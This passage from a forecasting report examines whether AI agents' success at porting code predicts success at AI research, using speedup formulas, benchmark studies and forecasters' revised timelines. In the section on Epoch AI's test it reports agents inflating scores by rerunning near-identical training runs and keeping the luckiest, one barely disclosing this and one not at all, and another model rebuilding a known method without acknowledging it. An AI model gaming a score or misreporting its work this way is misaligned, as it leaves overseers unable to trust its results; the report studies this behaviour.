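The value of k also has to account for human time. If checking and repairing a port takes a quarter as long as writing it by hand did, k cannot exceed four, however fast the agent is. With s at 30%, that limits the overall speedup to 1.29.

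The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to chip design, cautions that real work does not follow such a strict sequence. If one engineer is porting code while the team waits for an unrelated experiment, a faster port may not shorten the project, although it frees the engineer to help with something else.

Anthropic's figures get smaller as they get closer to measuring research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll, staff on its research teams estimated their output at about 4 times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic considers the code figure an overstatement and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4 times. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had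 made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Either a bottleneck or inflated measures of output would produce this pattern.

Faster labour doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount either, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. If AI sped up only port-like work, that work would have to make up at least 80% of the job for researchers to become even five times faster.

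### Cheap engineering leads to more engineering

When work takes less effort, engineers may do more of it. John Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law in 1988. He argued that people with a faster computer tend to take on larger problems instead of solving the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites both Amdahl and Gustafson.

If an engineer spends 30 of every 100 hours on port-like work, and that work becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 73 hours in total, a speedup of 1.37 times. If the engineer instead keeps spending 30 hours on port-like work, those hours produce what used to take 300. With the other 70 hours, the engineer now does 370 hours' worth of work in 100, or 3.7 times as much. The real benefit lies between these two figures, depending on how much the extra port-like work is worth.

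Data support this reply but also show that the larger figure is too optimistic. In METR's survey, the median worker reported being 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap because people take on less important tasks when AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard. The respondents were a convenience sample estimating their own productivity, and in an earlier METR study developers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

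Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. This work included exploration, small tools, tests and documentation. In a larger example from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it by hand.

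Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI judges estimated how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates for a single day's changes totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

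None of this shows whether cheaper engineering leads to better experiments. Greenblatt expects it to make complicated architectures more practical to try. He also considers an extreme case where AI does easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today at anything else. He thinks AI progress would still speed up enormously, perhaps through vast numbers of small experiments. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this possibility because it assumes researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions.

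### Cheap ports make more chips usable

A company that can port its software cheaply can also use chips that it would otherwise pass up. Suppose it could get 20% more computing power, but only on chips that don't yet run its software. If the ported software runs 80% as efficiently on them as on its current chips, the company's usable computing power rises by 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. More generally, if the extra chips add a share x of the existing computing power and run the software at relative efficiency e, usable computing power grows by a factor of 1 + xe.

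The gain speeds up work outside the port-like share, so the limit of 1.43 no longer applies. Suppose port-like work takes 30% of a project's time, waiting for experiments takes another 30%, and everything else takes 40%. If port-like work becomes ten times faster and the waits shrink in proportion to the extra computing power, then

speedup = 1 / (0.4 + 0.3/10 + 0.3/1.16) ≈ 1.45

Porting ten times as fast and using the extra chips therefore beats porting instantly without them. The benefit could be larger if computing power is the main limit on research, a possibility that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises but does not model.

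This reply has much less evidence behind it. Greenblatt says that cheap engineering makes using a mix of chips more practical, but he gives no figures. The best example is Anthropic's deal for AMD chips after Claude's weekend port, but the company might have signed a similar deal even if the port had taken its engineers months.

A port also doesn't increase the supply of chips. When chip makers can sell everything they produce, the chips one company gains are mostly ones another company loses. The world's usable computing power grows only if those chips would otherwise have sat idle or done less useful work, or if the new demand leads makers to build more. In early 2026 Greenblatt already saw signs that memory chip production was limiting the supply of AI computing power. Easy porting may therefore help a single company much more than it speeds up AI research as a whole.

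### The share changes as AI improves

Speeding up port-like work shrinks its share of the remaining time. In the 30% example, a tenfold speedup cuts it from 30 hours out of 100 to 3 out of 73, or about 4%. Further speedups can then save at most 3 hours, because people spend the other 70 on other tasks.

Reviewing code could become one of the largest parts of AI research engineering. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company has automated some of the checking, and found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Dropping human review would be risky because the AI review would have missed the rest.

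New human tasks may also keep appearing. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model, in which researchers repeatedly find that further progress needs contributions AI cannot yet make. They suggest watching whether staff keep taking on new kinds of hard-to-automate work, but give no data on this. Chan, Winter and colleagues say evidence is lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

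Companies can also make more of their work resemble a port by writing clearer specifications, building tests, and finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones. Greenblatt thinks they may find better ways to do this. The available data show only that AI is taking on more varied work. In the six months to August 2025, work on new features rose from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use at Anthropic, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%.

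This growth could mean that engineers are getting better at turning design problems into easily checked tasks. If so, success at porting would become evidence about a growing part of the job. The growth could also mean that Claude needs such checks less than it used to. In that case, research engineering could be automated without becoming any more like porting, and a forecaster would learn more from tests of open-ended work.

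## Does success at porting predict success at AI research?

In 2026, three studies tested AI agents on research. Some of the models they tested had also ported code, so the results can show whether models succeed at porting before they succeed at research, and whether models that are better at porting are also better at research.

### From a question to a paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished AI papers, so the answers were neither online nor in the models' training data. One was about the personas of language models and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a budget for GPUs and several AI reviewing tools. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work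 from 1 to 6, as they would a submission to a leading conference.

Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1, but the engineering had gone well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Only one technical problem, a bug in the scaffold, needed human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

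The agents failed because they gave up on ideas too early. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their token budget unused.

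Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. It found a better dataset but again made no new contribution, and it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the same model did both the engineering and the research in one project, so differences between models or scaffolds cannot explain why one went so much better than the other.

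### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's test had a clearer measure of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to invent a technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training before they could learn about SDPO. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's technique achieved.

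On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. The useful part seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

Both of Epoch AI's agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their agents' papers, which reported negative results honestly. A likely reason is that Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve and the others did not.

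Newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, which made the test more like a port because the models had a published description to follow. They still did not match the original method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the original either, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text.

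These follow-up runs weaken the idea that AI agents can already do the engineering and lack only research ideas. An agent that implements a training method from a paper has a specification, but each check requires a noisy, expensive training run. Sol can handle such work when the method is familiar. According to The Decoder, Sol independently did further training on OpenAI's smaller Luna model after a fairly vague instruction.

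Epoch AI tested only one invention. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its 2% score may reflect that restriction as much as any lack of skill.

### Choosing experiments

The most favourable results come from *TasteVal*, the benchmark of research taste in which a fixed agent does all the coding. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. People and models had the same limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

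The score compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same result.

1. Take the final scores of the expert and the model, and call the lower one s.
2. Find how many GPU-hours the stronger side had used when it first reached s. The weaker side counts as having used its whole budget.
3. Divide the expert's hours by the model's:

M = (expert's hours to reach s) / (model's hours to reach s)

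If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, M is 2. The overall figure averages M over repeated runs and then over tasks. It compares models with humans through intermediate reference models, because a direct comparison works badly for models far from human level.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, M doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then.

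*TasteVal* also measures the quality of the final result regardless of how soon it came, which doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. The two measures can diverge because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. If an expert uses the second half of the run to gain the last 5% of the score, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions from the models, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, though 72% of them combined known components and 8% changed one substantially. Much useful research may not require new components, at least on problems that fit within 40 hours on one GPU.

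*TasteVal* also assumes that somebody has already chosen the problem. In Anthropic's similarly named TASTE benchmark, models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

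### Did porting come first?

The date of a test is a poor guide to when an ability appeared, because it depends on when somebody ran the test. For example, XStack published its results a month after TasteVal, but the best model it tested was older than TasteVal's best. Comparing the same model's performance at porting and at AI research is more informative.

| Model | Porting | Research |
|---|---|---|
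| Claude Fable 5 | Did much of the Bun port (May 2026) | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 20 projects in XStack | 15% of SDPO's gain, and no new contribution on an unpublished question |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 20 projects in XStack | 1.12 times the expert baseline on four TasteVal tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 projects moved to TPUs, with some human help | 2.3 times the expert baseline in TasteVal |

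Fable 5 could port half a million lines of code under supervision but could not invent a useful training method. Bun merged the port into its main codebase on 14 May, and nearly five months later, in October, Epoch AI still had found no model that matched SDPO. That interval is a minimum for the gap between porting and invention. The gap will last until a model matches SDPO, and nobody knows when that will be.

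A lead of this kind is also easy to find. Models pass almost any easy test before almost any hard one, and they could write short functions years before either porting or AI research. A forecast requires knowing how long the lead usually lasts, and we can't learn that from a single interval that hasn't ended yet.

Success at porting gives little or no advance warning of skill at choosing experiments. METR (2026) published its summary of pre-release tests of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If that model scored 2.3 and scores double every three months, leading models matched the experts about 3.6 months earlier, in early June. That is three weeks after the Bun port and the same month as MirrorCode's release. This estimate is rough, because the uncertainty in Opus 5.5's score alone could put the date anywhere from March to early September. But the acceleration in TasteVal scores began in December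 2025, before agents wrote the C compiler or ported Bun. Opus 5 can both port most small research projects and choose experiments about as well as an expert.

The acceleration in AI research that forecasters want to predict also began some months before the first large ports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that a METR investigation found Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and dated the change to October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same investigation that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

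This is compatible with the failures on whole research projects. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI worked alone, so they had to choose a direction and recognise dead ends themselves. At an AI company, a researcher can make those decisions and leave the rest of the work to AI. Porting results may therefore better predict how much AI helps a researcher than when it can replace one.

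### Are better porters better researchers?

The table doesn't show whether success at porting predicts success at research, because most of its rows rely on different tests. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at porting in XStack, but the table has no research score that covers both. Sol beat Fable 5 at inventing a method, but nobody has given the two the same ports. Because of the restriction on Fable 5, their results are only weak evidence that the better porter does worse at research, even if one considers the Bun port a greater achievement than nine small projects.

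METR's time horizon is also not an easy common measure. METR (2026) warns that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR treated the model's runs.

XStack and TasteVal both include Opus 5 and Sol, but two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time. The probability of identical rankings by chance falls to one in six with three models and one in 24 with four, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance only if the tests share at least four models.

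Even in a bigger sample, general ability could explain why models that are better at porting are also better at research. Opus 4.5 scored 0.14 on the four TasteVal tasks, compared with 1.12 for Opus 5, and it could not yet write a C compiler fit for large projects. Opus 5 is better at both kinds of work, as it is at nearly everything.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let P be a model's porting score, R its research score and G its general ability. If P and R have nothing in common except G, and the relationships are roughly linear, their correlation is

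r(P, R) = r(P, G) × r(R, G)

Jaffe and Sherburn compared TasteVal scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability. Two straight lines, one for the models before GPT-5.2 and one for the rest, explained 95% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.97. If porting scores correlate with the same index at 0.9, which is only a guess, porting and research scores would correlate at 0.87 even if general ability were the only link between them.

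A forecaster should therefore check whether porting scores still predict research scores among models with similar index scores. If they don't, ports are only another measure of general ability, and the index already combines many of those. None of these studies makes that comparison.

### How training could break the link

A model's porting score could also rise without its general ability rising, because developers can train it specifically on porting. They can make thousands of practice tasks from public code and reward the model using the same checks that grade a port.

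Researchers have started working on how to train agents to reproduce whole programs, the skill MirrorCode tests. *ProgramGym* (2026) is about training environments for this skill, and it cites MirrorCode and earlier work that trained small models to write programs without seeing the source.

Suppose a porting score is P = G + T, where G is general ability and T is what the model gained from practising ports. While T stays near zero, a ten-point rise in P means a ten-point rise in G. If developers then add practice that raises T by six points, a ten-point rise in P means only a four-point rise in G. A forecaster who sees only P can't tell these cases apart and will expect too much progress in research in the second. Later, the forecaster could expect too little progress, because a porting score near its maximum can't reflect further gains in general ability.

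Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list easy grading and training to the test among the reasons that AI benchmark scores overstate performance on real work. They tried models on their own organisation's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%.

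MirrorCode was a narrow sample of work even before anyone trained for it. METR staff have said it is less representative than METR's existing tasks, even though those tasks already lean towards software that a computer can score. The obvious explanation is that few engineers ever get both a working program to match and many of the tests their code must pass.

One result suggests that the damage so far is limited. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four TasteVal tasks so that the model could not see its score or learn how it was calculated. If recent models owed their progress mainly to practice with visible scores, hiding the score should hurt the newer model more. But Opus 5 kept 49% of its original multiplier, while the older Opus 4.5 kept 40%. With only two models and four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

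The experiment also shows that an oracle helps in research. When Opus 5 could not see its score, its performance fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. The comparison with the experts is unfair to the model because they had seen their scores, but seeing the score seems to help about as much as doubling the computing budget.

### Skills that ports and research share

Success at porting may predict success at research because both arguably consist largely of finding out why a result is wrong. An agent that moves a training program to TPUs has to notice a suspicious number, think of possible causes and run an experiment to tell them apart. Researchers do the same with a new method. Training on ports might therefore build a skill that carries over, in which case T in the formula above would be useful for research too.

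Newer models also seem to help more with one kind of research engineering. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, working with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study assigned models at random, so differences in participants' skill are less likely to explain the result than they would be in a survey. But the task has a numerical goal and resembles the optimisation stage of a port, so the result is only weak evidence about harder kinds of research.

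Newer models are also more persistent. In *TasteVal*, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving their results after 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often found one solution and then only adjusted its settings.

It is less clear that persistence in a port comes from the agent itself, since failing tests prompt it to continue. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also received feedback, in fifteen rejections, and kept revising. The reviews identified most of the faults that the human experts raised, but they listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An agent working from a test suite doesn't have to decide which failures matter most, because every failure counts and it can fix them in any order.

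Checking results is the skill with the best evidence in both porting and AI research, and agents show the same weakness in both. In TasteVal, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied between identical training runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Epoch AI's agents exploited the same variation to inflate their scores. An agent porting research code faces this problem whenever it has to decide whether a difference in accuracy is due to a fault or chance. In the LoRA+ port, the agent blamed rounding for a real drop.

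If checking links success at porting to success at research, some ports are much better evidence than others. A high MirrorCode score shows that an agent can act on tests somebody else wrote. XStack hides the target, so an agent has to judge its own port, as Opus 5 did by comparing its results with the published ones. An agent could also run the original several times, work out how much its results vary and set its own limit for an acceptable port. The best researchers in TasteVal did this kind of checking, and the models mostly did not.

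## Which forecasters changed their minds over such tasks, and why?

In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised his probability that AI companies would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had been better than he expected, and he thought companies would greatly increase the computing power they used for training that year. But much of his essay is about another surprise, that agents could often do huge software tasks if a machine could check the results cheaply.

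Greenblatt had moved in the opposite direction the year before. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explains that he had thought models might reach an 8-hour time horizon by that summer. They fell short, and he concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, was substantially less likely before 2029.

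### Greenblatt's argument

The argument concerns easily checked tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

1. On such a task, an agent can write its own tests, run them and fix whatever fails. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the result, because the agent can discover it later and try again.
2. Easy checking helps during training, when developers can reward a model for passing tests, and again when the agent is at work. Greenblatt thinks the help at work matters more. Agents seem to do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only their developers can check.
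3. Agents can therefore complete much longer tasks of this kind. Greenblatt had expected their 50% time horizon to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now puts it at about 20 times, and thinks well over 100 times is plausible.
4. Beyond some point, each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the one before, because an agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes can work on a task of any length.
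5. AI is therefore more capable than he had thought, and progress on at least one kind of work is already speeding up in this way. Agents this good at easily checked tasks might also speed up AI R&D itself.

Multiplying METR's horizon of about 12 hours by four gives 48 hours, by 20 gives six working weeks, and by 100 gives about seven months. Greenblatt's estimate for March 2026 was between a month and several years, if the agents had a good scaffold and could spend about as much as a human would cost.

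A simple model shows how the fourth step could work. Suppose an agent makes m serious mistakes per hour of human-equivalent work and overlooks a share u of them. If mistakes occur at random and a single overlooked one ruins the task, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−mut), so the 50% horizon is ln 2 / (mu). With one mistake an hour, the horizons are:

| Share of mistakes overlooked | 50% time horizon |
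|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours |
| 5% | 14 hours |
| 1% | 69 hours |
| 0.5% | 139 hours |
| None | Unlimited |

The agent has to catch five more mistakes in every hundred to double its horizon from 7 to 14 hours, but only one more in every two hundred to double it from 69 to 139 hours. The last few mistakes may be much harder to catch. A good test suite makes that less likely, which is why Greenblatt expects the acceleration to start earlier on easily checked tasks than on others.

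The model leaves out differences between tasks. If the 50% horizon were a year of work (2,000 hours), the model would put the 90% horizon at about 300 hours. Greenblatt expects only hours or days because, he says, success depends more on which task an agent gets than on luck within a task. Agents may therefore complete some year-long tasks nearly every time and fail some day-long ones nearly every time, so the length of one successful port is little help in predicting whether the next will succeed.

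### His private trials

Greenblatt also tried such tasks himself, using a scaffold he had written. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years, and they did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor in both projects. In one, the agents came close to a large commercial program or beat it in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

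He spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse for other tasks. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going when they stopped too early. He hasn't named the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates. The agents also left most of the work undone, since even 12 months of progress on a three-year project is only a third of the job, and the rest could be harder.

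On an AI research task, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. This task was also easy to check, but it involved improving something experts had already optimised well. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The contrast suggests that being able to check results easily helps much less when a task needs new ideas.

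Greenblatt had similar trouble when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. Agents could do parts that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they made questionable choices and sometimes wrongly judged a result to be good.

### The evidence he gives against his own view

Greenblatt doubts that better scaffolds would close most of the gap between METR's tasks and easily checked ones, because models lack some of the abilities that METR's tasks require. He also thinks models' horizon on a typical task inside an AI company is a third to half as long as on METR's tasks. On his figures, their horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked tasks as on typical AI company work.

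He considers judgment the main weakness and thinks it is improving more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. Outside the areas where developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, he thinks judgment depends mostly on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. He guesses that pretraining advances at a third to half the speed of AI as a whole, although he thought it might speed up in 2026.

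One of his reasons for caution has since weakened. In the spring he thought AI was at least several years from using expensive computing as efficiently as the best human researchers. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken the experts on this measure in *TasteVal*, though only in small experiments on problems people had already chosen.

### His forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind. Nobody has published a measurement that could settle this. Such a measurement would require many projects that each take people years, chosen before anyone knew whether agents could do them.

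The best example is the Bun port, an estimated three engineer-years of work. But Sumner supervised it closely, and one success cannot establish a 50% success rate. In MirrorCode, where agents worked alone, the best-documented success was a task that would take a person weeks or a few months. So "years" looks plausible for well-supervised ports, but there is no good evidence for "decades".

Greenblatt's lower forecast for reliable success looks better supported. The strongest agent in XStack failed on a quarter of the projects, all of them small. However, the agent could not see the number it had to reach, so these tasks were not entirely easy to check. Greenblatt also expected AI progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, and METR's estimate for Anthropic agrees with that.

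Direct evidence that AI was speeding up research would have changed his forecast more than further successes of this kind. In April, in another essay for Redwood Research, he responded to Anthropic's report that its staff felt four times as productive. He argued that the true gain was probably about 1.55 times, measured as how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to get as much done. If he came to believe the figure of four, he would halve his median estimate of the time until "parity" in AI R&D, from five years to two and a half. Parity is the point at which the leading AI company would lose less by firing all its AI R&D staff than by going back to the AI of 2020.

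Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues say METR's November estimate implies that AI has already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, the situation Greenblatt had thought very unlikely in April had nearly come about by November.

### Cotra and the project made of small tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at METR, revised a prediction within two months of making it. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year was 24 hours. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she raised her forecast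 to over 100 hours.

Cotra thought agents' time horizon had already passed 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a web browser, writing a C compiler and porting a very large game. These tasks would take a person weeks or months, and agents had done them imperfectly but better than she would have expected from METR's time horizon.

To explain this, Cotra suggests that many projects lasting a month or more are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", much as a test with a hundred simple sums is a hundred short tasks, so agents could complete them without having to work coherently for months. An engineer fixing one failing test can't usefully split the work line by line with a colleague, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and companies nearly always split a project that takes several person-years among a team.

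If large projects could be split entirely into smaller tasks, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and written records would replace a shared memory of the whole project. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore proposes measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need.

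Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People do better work when they understand the whole project, and written tasks don't capture all of that understanding. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that people could do without that understanding might take two months. The Bun migration supports both her idea and her doubt, because the agents worked on small pieces but relied on Sumner to coordinate the whole project.

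A commenter on Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research thought AI succeeded on the longest tasks mainly because they could easily be delegated to a huge team whose members knew little about the whole project. The commenter expected weaker results on work that is hard to divide, which would include research where each experiment determines what to try next.

Although Cotra raised her time-horizon forecast more than fourfold, she left her probability that AI R&D would be fully automated in 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had told her this was too high, but she kept it because of the new evidence. She thought that even predicting full automation of software engineering required an aggressive reading of the evidence, and that research also needed judgment and creativity. But she could no longer find a solid trend showing that full automation was far away.

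In August, she checked ten of her other January forecasts. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but not on tasks such as organising a wedding. She did not think this should automatically raise her probability of full automation, partly because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such milestones are also easier for AI.

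### Clark's 60%

Jack Clark gives a much higher probability than Greenblatt for the same date. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two.

Most of his evidence concerns engineering:

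- On SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.
- On CORE-Bench, where agents run a paper's code to reproduce its results, scores rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months.
- On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, they rose from 16.9% to 64.4%.
- On PostTrainBench, where agents further train small language models, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people at AI companies.

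PostTrainBench is the closest of these to the daily work of an AI company, and it is also where agents were furthest behind people.

Clark has much less evidence that AI can produce new ideas. In one example, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. He accepts that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks patient engineering may be enough.

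The evidence from mathematics soon became much stronger. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Clark acknowledges that mathematics may be unusually suited to AI. In AI research, the agents that Epoch AI tested in October still could not invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans.

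Greenblatt and Clark had seen similar engineering results, so they disagree mainly about the work that would remain once engineering is automated. Greenblatt expects poor judgment to hold agents back, while Clark thinks relatively uncreative systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly. Their milestones also differ slightly, since Clark's is a system that could plausibly build its own successor and Greenblatt's is the point at which removing the people from a leading company would barely slow it.

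### How the AI Futures Project treats coding

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario, came close to estimating the lag between automating code ports and automating research engineering. It listed the abilities an AI would need to gain before it could do all the coding at an AI company.

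One milestone was handling month-long projects in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests supplied. The next was doing the same work with no supplied tests and only a vague description of the goal. Lifland's median for the gap between the two was six months and Jurkovic's was three, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch said 18 months. All three figures assume the pace of AI progress in 2024.

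Bun was about the right size for the earlier milestone, but the milestone also required 80% reliability across a wide variety of projects, so a single supervised port doesn't meet it. The forecasters also had only small experiments to guide their estimates of the lag.

The group's later model doesn't count ports separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to fully automated AI R&D into two stages:

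1. An "Automated Coder" can replace all of a company's coding staff. The model predicts its arrival mainly by extending METR's time-horizon trend.
2. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" also matches the best human researchers in research taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

Code ports are mainly evidence about the first stage, automating coding. Automated coding helps a company reach the second stage by speeding up experiments, but it helps less as the company runs short of computing power.

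In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new METR data as the main reason. Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder must complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a comment, the AI Futures Project said the two men's biggest disagreement outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will reach that level.

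By August, the group preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or how quickly the doublings will shorten. The simplest version of the new method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's speed-up, U the speed-up an Automated Coder would give, and d the doubling time, then

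time remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time d at five months. These estimates give about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the forecast would shorten to about 15 months. A successful port affects this forecast only if it changes the estimate of how much faster engineers work.

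Lifland and colleagues made the largest revision in November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. They revised their forecasts because of METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress, which already includes any contribution from code migration.

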